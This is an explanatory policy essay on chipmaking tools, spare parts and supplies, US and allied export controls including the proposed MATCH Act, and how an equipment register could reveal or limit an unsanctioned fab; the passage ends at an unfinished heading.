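# Tracking chipmaking equipment, spare parts and consumables to find or stop an unsanctioned fab

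## What a chip factory depends on and why anyone would track it

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines are known as tools, and only a few companies, called vendors, build them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Vendors usually service the tools they sell. Other firms, many of them Japanese, make the liquids, gases and patterned plates that the tools need to run.

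Because there are so few suppliers, governments already use export rules to control who can buy some of this equipment. Some proposals for governing AI would go further and require detecting an unauthorised fab or shutting it down. Whether tracking can help do either depends on what a fab needs, how often it needs it, and who else could supply it.

### One wafer through the fab

A wafer begins as a polished slice from a cylinder of nearly pure silicon. Turning it into working chips involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a primer for ASML. Most of those steps repeat one cycle, because a chip has dozens of layers and each layer needs its own pattern. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2021) catalogued the tools for each part of the cycle in a survey of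 the chip supply chain.

A wafer with a thin film to be patterned enters a resist processing tool, or track. The track applies photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and spins the wafer until the coat is even. The main supplies at this step are photoresist and solvents.

The wafer then moves to the lithography tool, a stepper or scanner, which shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design. The tool's lenses shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. In deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, the light comes from a laser that needs fresh krypton or argon mixed with fluorine from time to time. The wafer then returns to the track, where a developer liquid dissolves the resist that the light has struck and a bake hardens what remains.

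Before the new pattern becomes permanent, a measuring tool checks the overlay, meaning how closely the pattern lines up with the layer beneath. Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry, explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that the check comes at this point because the fab can still strip the resist, coat the wafer again and repeat the exposure with corrections if the error is too large.

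If the overlay is good, an etcher cuts the pattern into the film. Dry etchers do this with reactive gases and can carve fine, steep shapes. Wet etchers use liquid baths, which cost less but cut sideways as well as down. For layers that will hold transistors, an ion implanter fires charged atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the exposed silicon to change how well it conducts. The remaining resist shields the rest of the silicon, and a stripping tool then removes it.

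Implantation damages the silicon crystal, so the fab heats the wafer to repair the damage and let the implanted atoms spread. A tube furnace heats a whole batch in a cylindrical chamber. Rapid thermal tools do a similar job on one wafer at a time with lamps or lasers, in seconds or even milliseconds. Furnaces use very pure gases, including oxygen and nitrogen.

Deposition tools lay down the next film. Chemical vapour deposition forms it from gases. Sputtering knocks atoms off a solid block, called the target, which must be replaced as it wears away. A polishing tool then flattens the surface with an abrasive slurry and a pad, which both get used up. Between many of these steps the wafer passes through cleaning baths, typically of acids, ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and very pure water. Inspection tools look for defects and measure film thickness and line width. They consume almost nothing,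 but without them engineers would discover a fault only weeks later, when finished chips failed. The wafer then returns to the track for its next coat of resist.

### What the node changes

A node is a generation of this process, and its name is a length, such as 180 nm, 28 nm or 7 nm. A smaller length means a more advanced node. By CSET's rule of thumb, each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. The length is now a label and does not measure any particular part of the chip.

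The lithography tool does most to decide which nodes are within reach. A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature that it can print in one exposure:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ lens size

Here "lens size" is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a factor for how much blur the process can tolerate. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Immersion lithography also prints finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which has the effect of a larger lens. For an immersion scanner with 193 nm light, a k₁ of 0.27 and an aperture of about 1.35, the formula gives a little over 38 nm, in line with the limit Graphien states.

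| Light source | Wavelength | Finest node in CSET's 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp (i-line) | 365 nm | 350 nm |
| Krypton fluoride laser (KrF, a DUV source) | 248 nm | 150 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, dry (ArF, DUV) | 193 nm | 65 nm |
| Argon fluoride laser, immersion (DUV) | 193 nm | 7 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 5 nm |

Water accounts for only part of the jump from 65 nm to 7 nm on the same wavelength. The rest comes from multipatterning, in which the fab splits one dense layer into several sparser patterns and prints them one after another. At 7 nm, Graphien writes, a handful of critical layers need three to four passes each. If five layers need four passes each, the fab makes 20 exposures where a finer tool might need five, and each extra pass uses more resist and scanner time.

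Every extra pass also adds a chance of misalignment. A fab can reduce this risk by sending a wafer through the same scanner for all its critical layers, since moving between machines nearly doubles the overlay error. It can also run the scanner more slowly, measure more often, or redo more exposures. All of these reduce capacity. In Graphien's example, a fab that has to redo 30% of its exposures needs 30% more scanners. A shortage of scanners therefore reduces a fab's output at this node and raises the price of its chips well before it stops production.

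### Tools, service and supplies

A fab buys the goods in this cycle on very different schedules. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) divides chipmaking inputs into consumable materials and non-consumable tools. For tracking, it helps to add a third category between these two, the parts and service that a tool needs for as long as it runs.

A fab buys a tool once and may then run it for decades. Outsiders can most easily record or block the tool when it is sold, shipped or installed. A later ban on sales does not affect tools already in the fab. When buying, though, a fab can depend almost entirely on one country or company. In a comment to the US export-control agency, CSET put Japan's share of the market for tracks at 96%. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026) puts ASML's share of the market for immersion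 scanners at 98.7%.

Such shares can fall. Between 2019 and 2024 Chinese toolmakers gained about eight percentage points of the market in both polishing and dry etching tools, according to CSET, which still counts lithography as China's critical constraint. The first Chinese immersion scanners may now be on their way to customers. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai aims to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with some critical parts from Japan, according to two people familiar with the programme. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) treats a batch of five as machines still in development. That seems the safer reading until a fab reports steady production with them.

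Fabs regularly need parts and service. ASML keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and Gilli and colleagues report that each one trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. They describe an engineer who caught a coming failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. Their account covers EUV systems, which need constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. Immersion scanners need less attention. Graphien puts their uptime above 97% and says they can run for months without intervention. Losing the vendor's help may therefore have little effect on a fab at first, and the damage depends on which part breaks and whether anyone else can replace it.

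Supplies run out fastest, because every wafer uses them up. A fab that doubles its wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins each month, needs about twice as much resist, gas and acid. Deliveries of these supplies can therefore help show how large a fab is and whether it is running. A fab can also depend on foreign firms for supplies long after it has its machines. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A Chinese-made scanner would not by itself increase that share.

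Photomasks don't fit this scheme well. A mask is hardly a consumable, since it can print a great many wafers. But each mask works for only one design, so a fab needs a new set to make a new chip.

### Two unsanctioned fabs

An unsanctioned fab is one that operates outside the rules meant to bind it. Its owner may or may not be on a sanctions list, and the fab need not be secret. It may be legal where it stands and still violate another country's export controls.

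Fab A is a small plant with old tools for wafers 200 mm across. It makes chips that are simple by today's standards, at about 180 nm. A KrF stepper can print them in one exposure, so the fab needs no immersion scanner or immersion resist. Around 2000 this node was the leading edge and was used for desktop processors. Today it suits microcontrollers, the small processors that run motors, pumps and sensors. According to CSET, Chinese firms were already making KrF resist good enough for 150 nm by 2021, so the fab can also choose from more suppliers.

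Fab B is larger and makes AI processors at about 7 nm, using immersion scanners and multipatterning. It uses 300 mm wafers, as does 99.7% of world capacity at 45 nm and below by CSET's count. Its nearest real counterpart is the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that N+3, the latest version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process, matches the transistor density of a comparable process at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, without EUV, but lags modern processes in speed and efficiency. Nobody needs to search for SMIC, so the open questions are how many advanced chips it can make and whether anyone can limit the number.

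### Why AI governance cares

Some proposals would put safety checks into hardware. In an ambitious version, *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the group Beneficial AI Research, want AI processors to run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys set rules. They also want chip plants to sell only processors with such checks. They concede that some of the components do not yet exist. Even a much weaker check, such as one on a processor's location, binds only people who use chips that contain it, and a fab outside the rules could leave it out. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list "rogue GPU creation" among the things to prevent, and would secure chip factories and their supply chains soon after nuclear weapons and biological laboratories.

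Fab A cannot make a competitive AI processor, but it could make a controller that runs a drone or a DNA synthesiser without requiring a proof, and someone with the skill to rebuild the device could swap it in. This is an inference from Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, not a point they make. The danger is remote for now because nobody needs a secret fab to get an ordinary microcontroller. They are on sale everywhere, and the industry shipped 1.15 trillion chips of all kinds in 2021 alone, by Li's figure. Fab A would become important only if the rules one day covered simple chips too and the old stock grew scarce or obsolete.

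Fab B matters for computing power because developers need large numbers of advanced processors to train and run the strongest AI models. In China, manufacturing now limits the supply of these processors more than design does. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for SMIC's production capacity. An unsanctioned fab of this kind would add processors that are not subject to any check.

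Fab A would also need to process far fewer wafers than Fab B before it mattered. A wafer can hold thousands of small chips or only a few dozen large ones. A hundred wafers from Fab A could yield a few hundred thousand controllers, while a hundred from Fab B would yield at most a few thousand AI processors, including faulty ones. Fab A could therefore do harm with a small amount of supplies, while Fab B needs a large, regular supply.

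### Revealing a fab and stopping it

A measure can reveal a fab, stop it, or do both. Revealing a fab means that outsiders learn that it exists, where it is, what it makes or how much it makes. Stopping a fab means keeping it from making chips, or at least limiting their number or quality.

In 2023 a new Huawei phone showed that China's SMIC could make 7 nm chips, which US controls were supposed to prevent. Analysts have kept taking Huawei's processors apart since then, and *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that traced the newest one to SMIC's N+3 process. A teardown can show how a chip was made, but it doesn't show how many the fab makes or stop the fab from making more. Almost three years after the 2023 discovery, SMIC's plants were running at 93.7% of capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer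 prices* (James, 2026).

The Netherlands banned EUV sales to China in 2019 under American pressure. Immersion scanners and multipatterning proved sufficient to make 7 nm chips in volume, as Graphien recounts, although the ban had assumed that this required EUV. The ban still limits production at 5 nm and below, where Gilli and colleagues see no current alternative to ASML's machines for the most advanced AI chips. It can do this without anyone knowing about a particular fab, but it doesn't help find one, and it gave no warning of what SMIC was doing with the older scanners it already had.

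The aims of finding a fab and stopping it sometimes conflict. A vendor's engineers who work inside a fab can see which tools are running and which parts wear out. If a government orders them to leave, the fab loses their help, but outsiders also lose one of the few regular sources of information about what happens there.

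## Deciding which machines and parts to control

A fab uses hundreds of tools and many more parts, and no government could license or track them all. Policymakers have to choose the few items that an unsanctioned fab would most need, or whose movements would reveal it.

### What makes an item worth controlling

A good candidate for control has few suppliers, so that a handful of governments can agree on a rule and enforce it. It has no ready substitute, either from another maker or through a different process. Few units should already be in fabs and warehouses, because a ban on new sales doesn't affect those. An inspector or customs officer should also be able to identify it.

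EUV scanners meet every criterion for control. ASML is the only company that sells them, it has never delivered one to China, and a single machine fills dozens of freight containers.

New immersion scanners are nearly as good a target. ASML makes almost all of them, and the Chinese programme to build them is still small. But Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, already own many ASML machines, so a ban on sales would limit Fab B's growth but would not shut it down.

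Older KrF steppers are poor candidates for control, mainly because so many exist. ASML, Nikon and Canon have sold them for decades, and Fab A needs very few. Suppose each wafer needs 20 exposures and an old stepper handles 50 wafers an hour. One machine running continuously could then do all the exposures for 1,000 wafers in 400 hours, or about 17 days. A control that blocked nine out of ten sales of used steppers might still let Fab A buy the one it needs. Blocking the same share of immersion scanner sales would badly limit Fab B.

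Furnaces are a poor choice on every count. Companies in several countries make them, China included, and solar-cell factories use similar ones.

Components vary too much to judge as a class. A bill now before the US Congress would require officials to assess several by name, including the light sources of DUV scanners, the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat with electric charge, and the radio-frequency generators that power the reactive gas in an etcher. Two companies, ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, dominate the supply of DUV light sources. Radio-frequency generators, by contrast, have buyers in other industries and look much like other power electronics. Components have one advantage over whole tools as a target because many wear out and a fab has to keep buying them. The Japanese parts in the new Chinese scanners suggest that Chinese toolmakers need them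 too.

| Item | Suppliers | Ready substitute | Existing stock | Easy to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | One | None | No ASML machine in China | Yes |
| Immersion scanner | ASML, with others far behind | A few Chinese machines | Large | Yes |
| KrF stepper | Several | Other used machines | Very large and scattered | Yes |
| Furnace | Many | Many | Very large | Often not |
| DUV light source | Two main makers | Few | Spares and units inside scanners | By a specialist |
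| Radio-frequency generator | Several | Some | Large | Often not |

### How present rules draw the line

The most familiar kind of export control is a list of goods described by their technical performance. One entry in the US Commerce Control List covers immersion scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less with an overlay error of no more than 2.4 nm, measured when the same scanner prints both layers. Such a rule can apply to every buyer in a country, so it can block exports to a fab that nobody knows about. But a scanner with an overlay error of 2.5 nm falls outside the entry, and a fab that accepts lower output could still use it to print fine features.

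Governments also restrict sales to named buyers. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, and exporters need a licence to send either company goods under US jurisdiction. The owner of an unsanctioned fab can try to buy through a new company until officials link that company to the owner.

End-use rules apply regardless of who the buyer is. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence for goods they know will help a fab in China make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly 16 nm and below. Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends largely on what the exporter knows. A company can use many of the same tools on a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line, so a seller who receives an order for one more etcher may not know which line it is for.

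A US rule about goods, buyers or uses covers a Dutch machine sold from the Netherlands only if the US claims jurisdiction over the machine. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with US technology or in plants that depend on it. Under the de minimis rule, it also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25% by value for goods going to China.

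The United States has already used its rules on American content to put pressure on an ally. In October 2023 it cut the permitted share of American content to zero for two of ASML's older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced fabs in China. The cut did not apply to exports from a country with a matching control. The Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for both models in September 2024 and so took over the licensing decisions. When the United States widened its foreign direct product rule that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other partners.

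### Used tools, parts and sales inside a country

All three countries control machines based on what they can do, so a used scanner that fits the description needs an export licence just as a new one does. Their rules differ more after delivery. American law treats a change of user or use within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", which can require a licence just as an export can. If a fab in Shanghai sells a controlled American etcher to a fab in Wuhan, the seller may need a US licence, but the US government will learn of the sale only if someone reports it.

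Dutch and Japanese controls apply mainly when goods leave the country. Officials can grant a licence on the condition that the buyer promises not to pass the machine on, but later owners have made no such promise. Neither country has an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

The Dutch regulation that took effect in September 2023 covers complete machines and the software and technology for them, and ASML needs Dutch licences to send spare parts and software updates for listed scanners. Engineers' labour is harder to control, because European law covers technical assistance mainly when it supports weapons or military use. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition and heat treatment. These additions are mostly whole machines, so they tend not to cover ordinary pumps, valves and power supplies. The Japanese rule does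 not name China, but it gives exporters an easier licence for some 40 friendly countries and regions.

The United States has the broadest rule on components. Exporters need a licence for any item on the control list that they know a Chinese company will use to develop or build chipmaking tools. A Japanese or European supplier of a similar part may face no such rule at home.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to remove these differences by law. On 2 April, a group led by Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues followed on 13 April with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Baumgartner then offered a softer replacement for his bill, the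 U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

The three texts follow the same sequence. US officials list the equipment and the fabs that they think need control. Diplomats then ask the allied countries that make such equipment to adopt two sets of rules. One requires a licence for listed equipment going anywhere in China or another "country of concern", such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The other covers almost all goods going to certain fabs and toolmakers. If an ally has not adopted both sets by the deadline, the United States must apply its own controls to that ally's exports. It may lift them once the ally has adopted both sets, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

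The bills claim jurisdiction over foreign products with any controlled American content, and over any product containing chips that were presumably developed or made with American technology or tools. Nearly all modern machines contain such chips. The bills also allow less direct control, by restricting what foreign companies do with American components. Washington could, for example, let ASML use light sources from Cymer's plant in San Diego only in scanners that will not go to China.

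The definition of covered equipment is close to the tests of suppliers and substitutes above. A tool or component qualifies unless a country of concern makes it both in large enough numbers and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill sets the threshold for numbers at 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern. A Chinese company that delivered five immersion scanners in a year would meet it only if those countries' total demand was six or fewer. Comparable means that makers of advanced chips elsewhere, such as TSMC, would be at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as ASML's. The Senate bill also fixes this comparison at the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not by itself take an item off the list. The House substitute sets no such date.

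| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Immersion scanners | All, whatever their overlay | All | Through control-list entries, with one technical condition removed |
| Components | Those that meet the supply test | Those that meet the supply test | The same test, plus a review of named components |
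| Advanced fabs | In countries of concern | With owners based in countries of concern | In countries of concern |
| Named chip companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | The same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restrict them |
| Licences for goods | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
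| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, and Hua Hong is a contract chipmaker. All three versions also cover the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, which could then lose foreign components as well as foreign machines. All three exclude existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run.

Because the Senate version focuses on ownership, it would cover an advanced fab that a Chinese company ran in a third country. The House substitute leaves out Huawei, Hua Hong and the long list of partners, although it would still cover an advanced fab that any of them ran in China. It also removes a condition on immersion scanners. The text is unclear, but the condition appears to be the one on overlay, and removing it would keep older and less precise scanners within the rule.

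Servicing has the same broad definition throughout, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Under a policy of denial, officials would normally refuse applications. The House substitute requires only a licence, but officials must also certify each year that they review service applications by the same standard as applications for goods. That standard is a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement may be less lenient than it appears.

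Congress had not passed any version by 5 December 2026, but the bill was close to a vote as part of the annual defence bill. In July, senators were reportedly going to add it to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By September it was in a package of agreed amendments, but the defence bill was stuck until after the November elections (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

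*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The compromise it describes would give allies 150 days and require ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier draft would have banned that servicing outright. A working licence system is more useful than a ban for tracking machines because officials learn from each application which tool needs attention and where it is, but few companies will apply if they expect a refusal.

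### Whether to control whole countries

The argument for countrywide controls is that officials may not know about every fab they want to stop. A list of facilities can include only fabs that someone has identified, and an end-use rule depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. A countrywide rule on immersion scanners would stop a sale to Fab B even if Fab B had posed as a maker of car chips. It would also make it harder to evade the rules through resale inside China, because no Chinese buyer could freely get new machines.

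A capability-based rule, which covers every machine able to do a certain job, deals with the problem of thresholds in a similar way. The original House bill takes this approach by covering all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Senate bill's sponsors say that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the current rules, and that American and allied companies should compete on equal terms.

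Such rules also affect much ordinary chip production. Fabs use immersion scanners for chips at 45 nm and 28 nm as well as 7 nm, and many of those chips go into cars and household goods. A countrywide ban would block new machines for all of these fabs to make sure that a few don't get them.

The Dutch government told Politico that the US claiming authority over ASML's sales through the MATCH Act was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It also objects to the economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s earlier *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit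 in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*.

Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some want protective measures at the European level, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The article also reports ASML's argument that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese tools. ASML has an obvious financial interest, since China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue this year. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington made a broader complaint, accusing the United States of politicising trade and warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow reports.

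ASML's argument deserves more weight than the company's motive might suggest. Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching and polishing while American controls were tightening. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML also has little reason to use an unproven domestic scanner, and toolmakers improve their machines by working with customers. But China was paying for its own lithography programme long before the MATCH Act, and it is already building immersion scanners. Any estimate of how much a complete ban would speed up the programme is a guess. If the scanners still need foreign parts, component controls could slow the programme down, which is the strongest reason to include components. Those controls will work only if Japan and the European suppliers join in.

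The dispute over authority could do more harm to tracking. ASML knows more than anyone else about where its scanners are and how they are running, and it answers to the Dutch government. A law that forced the Dutch government to comply might stop more sales but make the Dutch less willing to share what ASML knows.

### What the rules would do to Fab A

Current American rules would affect Fab A mainly through its location or its owner. In Russia, Iran or North Korea, broad sanctions apply to almost any American tool it might buy. In China, the end-use rule on advanced chips would not apply to a plant that makes 180 nm controllers. The Entity List would apply only if the owner, or someone buying on its behalf, were listed. In most other countries, Fab A could legally buy a used KrF stepper with little difficulty.

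The MATCH Act might change the position in China, depending on how officials interpret it. Fab A is not an advanced fab, so it would count as a covered facility only if it were connected with a listed company or a toolmaker. It is harder to predict which equipment the Act would cover, because the supply test has no node limit. If Chinese companies cannot make enough good KrF steppers, officials could decide that these machines qualify too.

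The Senate bill can be read even more broadly. It automatically includes equipment that already needs a licence for any destination in a country of concern. Iran and North Korea are countries of concern, and American rules require a licence for nearly everything sent to them. Taken literally, the clause would put even a 30-year-old stepper under countrywide controls in China. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since it would make their separate list of advanced tools pointless.

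Even on that reading, the countrywide controls would apply only in the countries of concern. Fab A could set up somewhere else and buy its stepper from a local dealer. If it stayed in China, it could buy one from another Chinese fab. The bill would require a licence for that sale as an in-country transfer, but a seller who ignored the rule would not have to move the stepper across a border or file a customs form.

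## Recording where each machine is

The Chinese fab that sold Fab A a stepper would not have to update any register either, because no public or international register of chipmaking tools exists. Governments and companies each hold some of the information a register would need, but they collect it for other purposes and nobody combines it.

### Who knows what today

Customs offices record machines that cross a border. International trade statistics put chipmaking tools under a single heading and give the value of each country's imports, and often the number of machines. They leave out serial numbers and don't cover sales within a country.

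Licensing offices know more about controlled machines, since an exporter has to name the model, the buyer and the intended site. But a licence shows only that officials allowed a machine to leave, not where it is five years later. The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common control lists, tell each other about some exports and licence refusals, but they keep no joint list of machines.

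Vendors have the best records. A vendor gives each tool a serial number and files its configuration, site, upgrades and repairs under that number. In a TechCrunch interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, ASML's chief executive claimed that the company can account for all its EUV scanners. He said ASML either tracks a scanner while a customer is using it or has taken it back after it was dismantled.

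A vendor keeps these files to sell service and upgrades, so they tend to become outdated once a customer stops buying either. If a fab sells an old Canon stepper to a dealer, Canon may learn of the sale only when a company it doesn't know orders a part. Each vendor records only its own machines and has no general duty to show the files to a government, and no outsider audits them.

The lack of a register has already caused trouble for the Dutch government. In September 2024 two members of parliament asked ministers how many ASML machines were operating in Russia, after a news report that Russians were using old ones to make chips for weapons (Van der Burg and Kamminga, 2024, *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga*). Without a register that contains this number, ministers depend on what ASML and the intelligence services know.

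### What a working register would contain

A register has to follow the machine through every sale, and it has to follow the machine's main parts too.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identity | Maker, model, year, serial number on the frame and in the software |
| Main modules | For a scanner: light source, illumination optics, projection lens, wafer stage, mask stage and control computer, each with its own serial number |
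| Capability | Wavelength, lens size, overlay and later upgrades |
| Owner | Legal owner, the company that runs the tool, and any bank or leasing firm with a claim on it |
| Site | Building and position in the fab, with the date of the last check |
| Status | In use, in storage, in transit, sold but not delivered, dismantled or scrapped |
| Transfers | Seller, buyer, carrier, licence number, dates of departure and arrival |
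| Scrapping | Who did it, who watched, and what happened to each module |

The modules need their own entries because they outlast the machine. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a 90% reuse rate for parts returned from the field and the factory. If that rate holds for retired scanners, most of their parts are reused elsewhere, and a register that lists only whole machines would lose track of them once the scanners are dismantled.

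The status entry needs more choices than "working" and "retired". Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that SMIC has bought a single EUV scanner, which remains in the Netherlands. Someone relying only on sales records would think the Chinese company had the machine.

No single party should be able to create or close an entry. The seller and the buyer would each report a transfer, the carrier would confirm delivery, and the vendor would report installations and module changes. Owners would submit a full inventory once a year. National inspectors would compare the reports and visit a sample of fabs. An international office would match one country's exports with another's imports. Vendors should help the inspectors, because they know how to identify a machine, but they shouldn't be the only auditors of their own sales.

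A list of a fab's tools reveals its capacity, and for Fab B that is the main use of the register. Suppose an immersion scanner can make 100,000 exposures a month and each wafer of AI processors needs 40 of them. A fab with one scanner can then make at most 2,500 wafers a month. Fab operators will object to revealing their capacity, but inspectors could keep individual entries confidential and publish only totals by country and type of machine.

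A government that protects an unsanctioned fab will not report honestly. The register would then hold only the exporter's half of the record, with the machine's last confirmed site and date. That is still useful for recent machines, because an export with no matching arrival gives investigators a serial number and a buyer to start from.

### How false entries would show

Someone could hide a machine by swapping its identification plate with that of a less capable model. An inspector can compare the plate with the serial numbers in the software and on the modules. The lens is the hardest part to disguise, because each projection lens has its own slight optical errors, which the vendor measured at the factory and can measure again. If the lens and the plate belong to different machines, at least one entry in the records is false.

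A seller can get a machine past customs by shipping the light source, the lens and the stages to different companies under different descriptions, and engineers then reassemble them at the fab. The register would show a frame with no lens at one address and the lens at another. Honest repairs leave similar gaps, so the rule would have to set a deadline for every main module to reach a machine, a declared store or a scrapyard.

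It is easier for an owner to report that a tool has been scrapped and then sell it. A photograph or a receipt for several tonnes of metal proves little. An inspector or vendor's engineer could provide better proof by watching someone break the lens and recording what happened to the other modules. If a supposedly destroyed light source later appears in a repair order, the vendor's computer can match its serial number to the scrapped machine.

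These checks fail if the hidden machine never again comes near a vendor or an inspector. A fab with its own mechanics and a store of old parts could avoid both for years.

### The dispute over an EUV scanner in China

In 2026 the United States and ASML disagreed about whether an EUV scanner had reached China, and neither could settle the matter in public. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that the US government believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. He raised the matter in a series of meetings, including one in April. Bloomberg first reported the dispute on 19 June, citing people familiar with the talks.

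By then, ASML had circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarises it from Bloomberg's report. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that it had decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and that customers could not remove or relocate one without its help because the machines need special handling.

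Senior US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, also accused ASML of exporting EUV-specific equipment to China, including special equipment for transporting the machines, and of not acting in good faith. They refused to provide documents because the information was sensitive. TechSpot notes that they did not say they had proof of a working EUV scanner in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any such proof.

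ASML denied both accusations, telling Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", as Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. A spokesperson also complained of earlier "unfounded rumours" that had hurt the company's reputation, according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026).

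The Dutch government gave ASML some support but disclosed little. A foreign ministry memo of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), described the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours. A week later the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), answered written questions from a member of parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. He wrote that the Dutch authorities act when they have reason to and that they were taking no enforcement action at that time. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence, but he agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls.

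The claim about a whole machine looks unlikely. Tom's Hardware reports that an EUV scanner weighs 180 tonnes, has about 100,000 components and takes several aircraft to ship. Someone would have had to take it from one of a small number of chipmakers, or intercept it during delivery, then install and run it without ASML's engineers. Nobody has reported that a chipmaker is missing a machine. However, most of the evidence against the claim comes from ASML, which would suffer badly if the claim were true.

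The accusation about parts is harder to judge. Fouquet told TechCrunch that 80% of what went into the first EUV machine already existed, based on earlier knowledge and products, so some parts or transport equipment may suit both EUV and older scanners. ASML's denial covers only items specially designed for EUV, so the officials and the company could be describing the same shipments differently. A register of modules might resolve this, but ASML's count of 340 whole machines cannot.

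China's own EUV work makes the question harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China, as Shah and colleagues note. An intelligence service that picked up signs of EUV work there might be seeing that project. This is a guess, since the US officials have not described their evidence. But because China may have built its own machine, a complete list of ASML machines would not prove that it has no EUV scanner.

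### What outsiders could have checked

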